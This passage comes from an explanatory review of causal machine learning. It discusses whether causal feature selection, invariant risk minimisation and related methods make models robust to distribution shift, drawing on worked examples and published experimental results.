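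Kilbertus and colleagues also argue that simple mechanisms can have complicated inverses. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. In some physical problems, a tiny error in measuring the effect produces a large error in the inferred cause. Anti-causal models often work well anyway, partly because many tasks require only a rough property of the cause, such as which digit someone meant to write. The researchers worry that a network that approximates the inverse well on familiar examples may approximate it poorly on inputs outside the training distribution.

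They propose using the causal model in its own direction, from causes to effects. To recognise a cat, a program could render three-dimensional objects from many angles until one of the pictures matched the photograph, then return the object's name. They prove that if the causal model is known and deterministic and the number of possible causes is finite, this search always either finds a cause that fits or establishes that none exists. However, more than one cause might fit, and checking them all would usually take far too long. The program could instead use an ordinary trained network to choose which causes to try first, then check those with the causal model.

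This reduces the need for training data that cover every situation, but it assumes we already have a model that can produce the correct effect for any cause. Few fields have such a model, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that it would otherwise have to be learned, which might itself be hard.

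## Can causal structure be learned from data instead of assumed?

The causal predictors in the previous section came from equations we wrote down in advance. Developers wouldn't have to assume which inputs cause the label if they could learn this from data. A dataset collected under one set of conditions is usually not enough to learn this, because systems with opposite causal directions can produce exactly the same data.

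Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. X might cause Y, with Y = 0.8X + noise, or Y might cause X, with X = 0.8Y + noise. If the noise has variance 0.36 in both cases, the joint distribution is the same, so no number of samples from it is enough to distinguish the two systems. They still differ under intervention. If someone sets X to 2, Y averages 1.6 in the first system and 0 in the second.

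A dataset from a second environment can show which variable is the cause. Suppose X causes Y, and X has variance 4 in the second dataset. The slope for predicting Y from X, the causal direction, is 0.8 in both datasets, but the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 in the first to about 1.10 in the second.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure:

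1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress the label on that subset and test whether the weights and the size of the errors are the same in every environment.
2. Discard every subset that fails the test.
3. Return the inputs that appear in all the remaining subsets.

We can try this on the disease example, in which exposure causes the disease and the disease affects a test result. Hospital A is the original. In hospital B, exposure varies more between patients (a variance of 4 instead of 1). In hospital C, the test is twice as sensitive. The table gives the regression weights, with the mean squared error in brackets.

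| Inputs used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (2) | – (5) | – (2) |
| Exposure | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Test result | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.44 (0.22) |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.5) | 0.2 and 0.4 (0.2) |

With data from A and B, exposure alone passes, and so do both inputs together. Exposure is the only input these subsets share, so the procedure correctly returns it. With data from A and C, exposure alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because the disease varies equally in both hospitals. These subsets share no input, so the procedure returns nothing. Changing the test can rule out the test result as a cause but can't establish that exposure is one.

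At a significance level of 5%, the test wrongly discards the true set of causes at most 5% of the time. When the test keeps that set, step 3 can return only inputs that belong to it. The procedure therefore has at least a 95% probability of returning no false causes, however poorly the environments were chosen. But it may miss some or all of the true causes. With a single environment, it returns nothing, because there is no other environment in which a relation could differ.

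Users of the procedure don't need to know what changed between the environments, but the label's own equation and noise must stay the same. The main version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the label and the inputs. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't create useful environments, because all the parts have the same distribution. Splitting it by something the label can't affect, such as the date a patient arrived, keeps the guarantee but may not reveal much.

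Peters and colleagues also prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on each input is enough to find all the causes. So is one extra dataset in which the noise of every input changes at once. For some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is almost always enough.

The number of subsets doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. Researchers can reduce this number by first discarding inputs that don't help prediction. Photographs are harder to handle, because they have thousands of pixels and it makes little sense to ask which of them cause the label.

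### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning suitable features instead of choosing among existing inputs. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ, such as the features a neural network computes from a picture, and a classifier w that turns those features into a prediction. It solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

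Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Without the condition, this would be ordinary training. The condition rules out features for which the best classifier differs between environments. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the best classifier gives grass a different weight in each, so a representation that includes grass should fail the condition.

Each condition contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this version hard to solve. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the conditions with a penalty:

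minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Now Φ is the whole predictor and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If multiplying the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss at w = 1 isn't zero and the penalty is positive. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the disease example, ordinary regression in hospital A gives the average of exposure and test result as its predictor. No rescaling improves this predictor in hospital A, but multiplying it by about 0.71 would lower its error in hospital C, so it receives a penalty. The causal predictor needs no rescaling in any hospital, so it receives no penalty.

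The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so even a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time if it ignores colour. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

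| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on pictures without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect reader of digits | 75 | 75 |

ERM and IRM were trained on the same pictures, but IRM also used information about which environment each picture came from. This helped only because colour matched the label at different rates in the two environments. If the rate had been 85% in both, the pooled data would have had the same distribution, but IRM would have had no basis for rejecting colour. IRM did slightly worse than ERM trained on pictures without colour, so anyone who already knew that colour was irrelevant would still have done better to remove it from the start.

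### How many environments are needed?

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but the guarantee Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models may require more environments as the number of inputs grows. They could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes invariant risk minimization (IRM) in a simple linear setting. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for dₑ "environmental" features. Given unlimited data from each environment, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

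A small example suggests why. Suppose two medical tests, P and Q, are equally noisy, and healthy patients' average score on each test is the negative of sick patients' average. In one hospital, sick patients average 2 on P and 1 on Q. In another, they average 1 on P and 2 on Q. Each test's relation to the disease varies, but the sum of the two scores averages 3 for sick patients in both hospitals, so its relation to the disease looks invariant. In a third hospital, where sick patients average 1 on each test, the sum would average only 2, and no other weighted combination of the tests is equally informative in all three hospitals. A photograph probably has far more features whose relation to the label varies than a developer has hospitals to collect data from.

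Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for the nonlinear case. Some nonlinear predictors nearly minimise IRM's penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training environments, but give the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs from an environment that differs enough from those. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed in that environment, these predictors have close to zero accuracy. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but not that training always finds one.

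### What the penalty misses

More environments don't always help, because the practical penalty is a weaker test than the original condition. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a version of Colored MNIST with two inputs, digit and colour. The label is +1 or −1, and a predictor outputs a number whose sign is its guess and whose size is its confidence. The digit indicates the wrong label 10% of the time. Colour indicates the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the loss (half the mean squared error) with unlimited data. "Simplified IRM" requires the slope in the penalty to be exactly zero.

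| Method | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The original version ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment. The simplified version still uses colour and does worse than ERM in the test environment.

We can see from its outputs how it gets past the penalty. When digit and colour both point to +1, it outputs 0.96, which is overconfident because the best values would be 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, it outputs 0.29, which is underconfident because the best values would be 0.38 and 0.50. Multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce one error but increase the other, and these effects cancel, so the slope is zero. This happens whatever colour's error rate is, and Kamath and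 colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments wouldn't solve the problem.

In this example, only the predictors' confidence suffers, since all three make the same guesses and are right 90% of the time in the test environment. With the error rates of the original Colored MNIST experiment, the simplified version does find the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very sensitive to limited samples, because a relation that is exactly invariant in the population rarely looks exactly invariant in the data.

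### Newer results on identifying causes

Recent theory suggests that fewer environments may be needed. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that two environments in addition to the original one can be enough to identify a whole causal graph, regardless of how many variables it has or how nonlinear its mechanisms are.

The proof compares how steeply the probability density changes with each variable across environments. The density depends partly on the causal mechanisms, which are the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's slopes from another's removes some of the mechanisms' influence. Dividing one such difference by another removes more. If X causes Y, the ratio for Y depends only on Y's own noise and is independent of X. The ratio for X isn't independent of Y, and this asymmetry shows which variable is the cause.

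The result requires that no variable causes itself, even indirectly, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the observed variables determine all the noise terms. Every noise term, including the label's, must also have a different distribution in the extra environments. Invariant causal prediction instead requires the label's noise to stay the same, so the two methods need different kinds of environments. Montagna and Locatello show that it's possible to detect from the data when some noise terms haven't changed, but they have tested their method only on synthetic data. Their method is also given the variables, whereas IRM has to find useful features in pixels.

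Even with enough environments, learning requires knowing which relation should stay the same across them. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) point out that different causal structures require incompatible kinds of invariance. If the features cause the label, patients with the same features should have the same chance of disease in every hospital. If the label causes the features, patients with the same disease should have the same distribution of features in every hospital. Applying this second requirement to hospitals A and B would make a model discard exposure, the actual cause, because patients with the same disease have different exposures in the two hospitals.

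Behnam and Wang's method tries three kinds of invariance and gives the most weight to the one the model can satisfy while still predicting well. The method assumes only that the causal structure is one of three, which is a weaker assumption than choosing one in advance. It also requires environments that differ in enough ways to distinguish the three structures.

Sometimes no feature of the input has a stable relation to the label. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, give the example of predicting people's answers to moral questions. Two panels may contain different mixtures of people, and people may choose which questions to answer according to their values. The same question then gets different answers in the two panels, even though any one person would answer it the same way in both. A method that looks only for invariant features of the questions may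 find nothing useful. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim instead assume that the relation from question and values to answer is stable, and train a model to do well on the worst mixture of people compatible with the data. They also stress that no one can tell from the training data alone which mechanisms will stay the same in the target domain.

### DomainBed and the choice of benchmark

The methods also have to work on real images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks that uses the same conditions to compare methods for handling new environments. Carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods. Kamath and colleagues describe ERM as achieving state-of-the-art performance in that work when combined with modern networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). In 2026, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim still conclude from standardised benchmarks that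 existing methods don't consistently improve on ERM. They attribute this partly to the methods assuming structure that doesn't match what real problems require.

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues replied that many benchmarks lack the shifts on which such methods would do better. Ignoring a spurious feature improves test accuracy only if that feature is less reliable than the stable features in the test environment. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 10% of the time in the test environment, and a model that identifies every digit correctly but ignores colour is 75% accurate. If colour matched the label 80% of the time instead, a model that used only colour would be more accurate, at 80%.

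The evidence partly supports this reply. Miller and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy are closely linked on most shifts, as we would expect if the features that help in training still help afterwards. But Teney and colleagues found that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy on some real data, and showed that the choice of models can hide this pattern. A benchmark can therefore look unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features when it isn't.

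Missing shifts also can't explain the results on Colored MNIST itself. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that ERM, IRM and four other established methods all fall to about 10% accuracy when the relation between colour and label is reversed. IRM was designed for this kind of shift, and Arjovsky and colleagues had reported that it reached 66.9% on a similar test.

The choice of validation data may explain the difference. In the original training environments, a model that uses only colour classifies 85% of held-out training pictures correctly, while a model that reads digits perfectly gets 75% right. A developer who selected settings by this score would choose the model that uses colour, even if IRM had produced a better one. Selecting models on data from the training period caused the same problem in the tabular experiments. If IRM needs validation examples from the target to work, part of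 its robustness comes from those examples rather than from the invariance principle.

Newer methods seem to do better. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method reaches 76% on the reversed version of Colored MNIST and is competitive on two collections of real images. Behnam and Wang report the best accuracy so far on three DomainBed datasets. However, these are the developers' own results, and DomainBed's original comparison of methods is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

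### What must a robust agent have learned?

Invariance methods try to make models robust by finding causal structure. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent robust to enough shifts must have learned a causal model, whatever its training method.

The measure of robustness is regret, which is how far the agent's average payoff falls below that of the best possible decisions in the same environment. The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable without taking the other variables into account, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The shifts also include mixtures, in which different interventions happen with certain probabilities.

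Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat patients without any information about them individually. Treating a sick patient is worth 1, treating a healthy one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the doctor should treat if more than half of the patients are sick. Normally 20% are. An observer doesn't know this figure but can see what the doctor would decide if an outbreak made a random fraction q of all patients sick. The share of sick patients would then be

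q + 0.2(1 − q)

This passes 50% at q = 0.375, where an optimal doctor starts treating. The observer can calculate from that value that 20% of patients are normally sick.

The observer then repeats the questions for a situation in which every patient has been exposed to a chemical. If exposure causes the disease and raises the normal share to 40%, the doctor starts treating at about q = 0.17. If exposure has no effect on the disease, the doctor still starts treating at 0.375, however strongly the two are correlated. The doctor's decisions therefore show whether exposure causes the disease.

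Richens and Everitt generalise this argument. For almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is small instead of zero, its decisions determine only an approximate model, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. While the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. For example, a doctor who starts treating at q = 0.40 has a regret of at most 0.04, and the observer would estimate that 16.7% of patients are normally sick instead of 20%.

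The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its payoff. Classification meets this condition, but most robot control doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax it.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment, so at least some shifts require the agent to change what it does.
- The agent has low regret under local interventions on all the environment's variables, and it either knows which shift has happened or can infer it.
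- The description of the environment includes all common causes, and each variable has a finite number of possible values.

Low regret is a stricter standard than the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors. In hospital C, ignoring the test is safe but gives high regret, because the best predictor for that hospital is much more accurate. To keep regret low, an agent must adapt its use of the test to each hospital, which requires knowing how the test responds to the disease.

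Advocates of causal learning can cite the theorem as evidence that causal knowledge is necessary for this kind of robustness, but it doesn't imply that developers must build that knowledge in. A large network trained on varied data might learn it without anyone making a causal assumption, and the theorem applies to that network too. Here, a network has learned a causal model if someone could reconstruct one from its decisions, even if it stores nothing that looks like a causal graph.

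The result does limit what data alone can achieve. An algorithm can produce low-regret decisions for all these shifts only if its training data and built-in assumptions together identify the causal model. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem. Labelled examples from one distribution usually can't solve it, for the same reason they couldn't show whether X caused Y. Unlabelled examples from the target can sometimes help, because a shift in the label changes the distribution of the inputs only if the label affects them.

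The theorem doesn't specify how many examples or environments would be enough, or compare the efficiency of training methods. It applies fully only to agents that are robust to a very large set of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model. For example, a shape detector handles any change of background without any information about why cows stand on grass.

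## Do causal restrictions make models more robust on real tasks?

In theory, predicting from only the label's causes helps when the other inputs change greatly but the way the causes produce the label stays the same. In the disease example, the causal predictor did better only when the test's sensitivity was far from its training value. Experiments are needed to test whether real shifts are that large and whether developers know enough about the causes to benefit.

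### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used all available features with models that used only causal ones. They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and 14 of the tasks came from the TableShift benchmark.

The shifts come from natural divisions in the data. The income model is trained on data from most regions of the United States and tested on New England. The unemployment model is trained on people with at least a high school diploma and tested on people without one.

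Nastl and Hardt used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. For diabetes, these features were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. A larger set of "arguably causal" features added those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. For example, diet affects the risk of diabetes, but people often change their diet after a diagnosis. Both sets left out "anti-causal" features such as high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely.

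| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, using up to 23 methods with 50 settings each. They selected models by accuracy on validation data from the training distribution. In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well in every task as those using the smaller causal set. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features often predicted the most common label for nearly everyone.

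Models that used only causal features didn't generally lose less accuracy after a shift either. In seven tasks, models that used all the features lost significantly less. The causal models had a clear advantage only for hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the most common outcome.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess on the training distribution, and in two tasks they did extremely badly after the shift. But adding them to the causal features improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks. This can happen because an effect of the label may predict poorly alone but still correct a prediction based on the causes, as the test result did in the disease example.

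Automatic methods didn't do better than the hand-picked feature sets. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only 1 of 6 tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal graphs from statistical independence between variables, returned causes in 4 of 14. For unemployment, one of the causes it returned was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

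### Were the shifts too small?

Nastl and Hardt say their results contradict the idea that causal theory's assumptions hold in data like these, but not the theory itself. One of those assumptions is that the inputs may change by any amount. In their simulations, the causal features gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy only when the shift was strong.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in more detail, re-examining three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many of the non-causal features had nearly the same relation to the label before and after the shift, so a model lost little by relying on them. Some features that Nastl and Hardt classed as causal were much less stable, including race and place of birth in the income task.

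Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation, which in its simplest form is

y = x + s·r + noise

They call x causal and r non-causal, and set s to 1 in training. A model that used both inputs did better while s stayed at 1, but a model that used only x did better when s changed to −1. This is much like the disease example when the test's scale was reversed.

But the simulation doesn't show that causal inputs are the stable ones. If we read the formula as a structural equation, r is also a cause of y, with an effect that changes. The results would be the same if we swapped the names "causal" and "non-causal".

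Machlanski and colleagues argue that the unstable "causal" features must be misclassified or affected by hidden variables. But a real cause can have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. Even if the causes determine the label in the same way everywhere, the invariance result applies only to all the causes together, so the relation between the label and any single cause can change when the other causes do.

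### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

Another possible explanation is that the tables leave out important causes. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden common causes are widespread in such data and that non-causal features can partly replace them. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but the data don't include those policies.

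In the ice cream stall example, warmth was the hidden cause. Suppose the model can now count sunhats as well as visitors. Sunhats don't cause anyone to buy ice cream. The sunhat count equals warmth plus random variation with a variance of 0.25. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Inputs and method | Training days | Days 2 units warmer | Sunhats up by 2, same weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors, with their true causal effect | 5 | 21 | 5 |
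| Visitors, ordinary regression | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Visitors and sunhats, ordinary regression | 1.7 | 2.1 | 8.8 |

Including sunhats as a feature makes the model much more robust to a change in the weather, because they indicate the hidden cause that has changed, but less robust to a change in fashion. So whether to include a non-causal feature depends on whether the hidden cause or the feature's relation to it is more likely to change.

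Reddy and colleagues also show that a hidden cause can reverse the apparent effect of an input. Suppose a patient's recovery score is 30 + dose − 3 × severity, and severity isn't recorded. Three hospitals treat patients with severities of 1, 5 and 9, and each hospital's average dose equals its patients' severity. The average scores are then 28, 20 and 12. Within each hospital, a higher dose raises recovery scores, but a model trained on the pooled data may estimate that it lowers them.

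In a similar simulation, ordinary regression, IRM and two other methods designed for new environments all learned the reversed relation. A model given summary statistics for each environment, such as the average input, learned the correct one. In the hospital example, the average dose indicates how ill the patients are. A developer could calculate this average for a new hospital without labelled patients there.

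### Which extra features helped?

Reddy and colleagues tested five methods on eight of the TableShift tasks, using the same three sets of features as Nastl and Hardt. Group DRO trains a model to reduce its loss on the training group where its loss is highest, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with ID before the slash and OOD after it.

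| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

XGBoost's OOD accuracy was 7.1 percentage points higher with all the features than with only the causal ones. Adding the arguably causal features accounted for 6.8 of those points, and the remaining features added only 0.3. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal set had the highest OOD accuracy. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from leaving out probable causes, and there is much less evidence against excluding features that clearly aren't causes. These are averages over five random settings per method,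 so careful tuning might change the small differences.

The table also shows that XGBoost lost about eight points even with all the features, which suggests that the shifts were large in at least one sense. They made prediction harder without making the additional features misleading.

### A proposed theory of hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues try to explain these results with information theory. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If X stands for the inputs, Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and E for the environment, then

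I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) + ½[I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)] − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the inputs carry about the label within each environment, and the last is information the model fails to use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the terms in brackets cancel when a hidden variable affects both inputs and label, provided the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. They conclude that a model should learn how the inputs relate to the label in each environment, instead of learning only the relations that are the same everywhere.

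The general formula is correct, but the terms in brackets don't always cancel. Suppose two equally large hospitals treat 60% and 40% of their patients. In the first, treatment cures everyone who receives it, and no one else recovers. In the second, a hidden difference between the two hospitals' patients reverses the effect, so only untreated patients recover. Treatment predicts recovery perfectly within each hospital. In the pooled data, 60% of patients recover with or without treatment, so treatment gives no information about recovery. The example still supports the practical advice, since a model given the hospital as well as the treatment can predict every outcome.

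Their measurements of hidden causes are also uncertain. They estimate I(Y; E | X), the change in the relation between inputs and label, at 1.9 to 2.1 in seven of the eight tasks. For a yes-or-no label, it can't exceed 1 bit, so the estimates must be too high. The relation could also change for reasons other than a hidden common cause. The best evidence for their explanation is a simulation with a known hidden cause, in which adding stand-ins for that cause reduced prediction error.

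### Were the features misclassified?

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features. To test how much this mattered, they removed causal features one at a time and added excluded features to the arguably causal set one at a time. They also tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these sets did significantly better than the full set of features.

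These tests make it unlikely that one mistake explains the results, but they can't rule out several mistakes at once. The diabetes task's 25 features can form more than 33 million sets, so 500 random ones are a very small sample.

Random feature sets beat the full set only on ASSISTments, a task where the model predicts whether a student at a new school will answer a question correctly. All of those sets lacked the same feature, the skill the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others, yet removing it improved the predictions. Nastl and Hardt leave the explanation to future work.

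### Imitation learning and the brake light

Extra inputs can do much more harm when a model's own actions change the data. In imitation learning, a model learns to choose actions by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the light can learn to brake only when the light is already on.

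Suppose a driver repeats the previous action 98% of the time. A model that copies the previous action is 98% accurate on new recordings of that driver. But if the model drives the car itself and starts with the brake off, it never brakes, because it only repeats its own last action. The brake light predicted braking in the recordings only because a person was deciding when to brake.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two models in a realistic driving game. Only one model was given the car's recent positions.

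| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. The experiment doesn't prove that copying past actions caused the worse driving, but de Haan and colleagues then produced the same pattern in simpler tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, for instance, they displayed the previous action as a number on the screen. More demonstrations helped in some tasks, but the model with the extra input needed many more of them to match the model without it, and in other tasks it failed completely.

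Their remedy doesn't require anyone to know the causes in advance:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding random sets of inputs, so that it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each set.
2. Run one of these policies in the real task and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the reward, choose another set accordingly, and repeat.

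For Pong, the program compressed the screen into 30 numbers, which gives over a billion possible sets of inputs. The regression estimates only 31 quantities because it assumes that the inputs' effects on reward add up, which helps explain why the method needs so few trials. On two simulated control tasks, the method performed nearly as well as a model without the extra input after tens of episodes. A competing method that also practised in the task needed about 1,500 episodes on the only one of the two it could handle. In Pong and one of two other video games, the method matched a model that used the same compression but never saw the previous action.

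The trials also provide data from the target distribution, since the model is acting for itself. The causal assumption makes this small amount of data more useful, because the only choice left is which inputs to use. The data is still needed, because the demonstrations alone gave no reason to hide the previous action from the model.

De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only on tasks to which they had added the misleading input themselves. It also works less well when each number in the input mixes several properties of the scene. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the remedy needs access to the environment during training, and proposes a method that doesn't. The new method relies on prior knowledge instead of trials, since it assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading input.

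Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, get information another way, by changing the state in which a task begins. Their method works without using rewards or asking the expert further questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influenced the expert, but they demonstrate it only on two simple control systems.

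### Learning what people prefer

A model that learns a reward function from human preferences has a similar problem. If people always prefer the robot that brings a cup without spilling, and that robot also always moves slowly, the comparisons don't show whether they care about spilling or speed. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned the wrong reward even from large numbers of comparisons. Demonstrations that people designed to be instructive reduced the number of examples needed but didn't remove the problem.

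People could also give reasons for their preferences. "It didn't spill" would rule out speed as the reason without a comparison between a slow robot that spills and a fast one that doesn't. But trusting these reasons is also a causal assumption, and it is only as reliable as people's knowledge of why they prefer something. The model still has to match the words to the right part of the robot's behaviour.

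### Causal structure as a preference

Developers can also favour causal features without excluding the others. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a program that builds new features by combining existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns of a table. The program first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the original features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then learns by trial and error which combinations improve predictions.

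The main part of its reward is

(change in validation score) × (1 + αΨ)

where Ψ is larger when the new features make more use of likely causes, and α sets the size of this bonus. A non-causal feature can still earn a reward if it improves predictions enough. The same factor also increases the penalty when features built from likely causes make predictions worse.

CAFE had the best score on 14 of 15 ordinary prediction tasks. When the researchers grouped features by correlation instead of estimated causes, its score fell by 8% on a wine-quality task and 3% on a house-price task. This suggests the causal grouping contains useful information, but these tasks did not include a deliberate distribution shift.

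They then tested CAFE under two kinds of shift. When artificial shifts left the causal mechanisms unchanged, CAFE's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competing programs. They also trained it on US census data from California and tested it on Texas and Ohio, and separately trained it on 2014 data and tested it on 2018 data. CAFE kept 91% to 95% of its in-distribution performance. GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance, did worse than the original features in two of the three census tests.

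The artificial shifts favour a causal method by design, so the census results are more informative. However, CAFE and GRFG also differ in ways unrelated to causes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the causal graph. Malarkkan and colleagues estimate this graph with a method that assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes, and nobody has checked whether the graph is correct for the census data. A rough graph may be enough when it only guides a search, but when a model is strictly limited to a list of permitted inputs, an error in the list can exclude a useful feature.

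### What was known, and what changed?

The experiments differ in both their causal information and their shifts.

| Study | Information about causes | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | Expert judgement, probably incomplete | New regions and groups of people, with many non-causal features still reliable | Strict selection lowered accuracy |
| De Haan and colleagues | Found through trials in the target task | The expert's past actions no longer available as a guide | Hiding inputs restored most of the performance |
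| Malarkkan and colleagues | Estimated from training data, unchecked | Other states and a later year | Smaller losses than similar programs without causal guidance |

Causal selection helped most where the misleading input became useless and could be identified from a few trials. It did worst where the list of causes was short and the excluded features remained informative. With so few studies, we can't separate the effects of better causal information and a more severe shift.

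Nastl and Hardt suggest a medical problem where causal methods might do better. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would remove the treatment that had kept them alive, so the shift would be severe for the patients the model was most confident about.

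A list of causes alone wouldn't prevent this mistake, because asthma does affect a patient's risk and a causal selection method would probably keep it. The model would also need information on which patients received intensive care and how that care changed their risk. If every asthma patient in the data received it, information about its effect on them would have to come from elsewhere.

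## Are other data-efficient methods more robust too?

Developers more often reduce the need for training data by starting from a better pretrained model, building a known symmetry into a network or training on altered copies of their examples than by selecting inputs that cause the outcome. These methods could plausibly help with distribution shift too, because a model that needs fewer training examples has less opportunity to learn patterns that hold only in those examples.

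### Language models that need fewer examples

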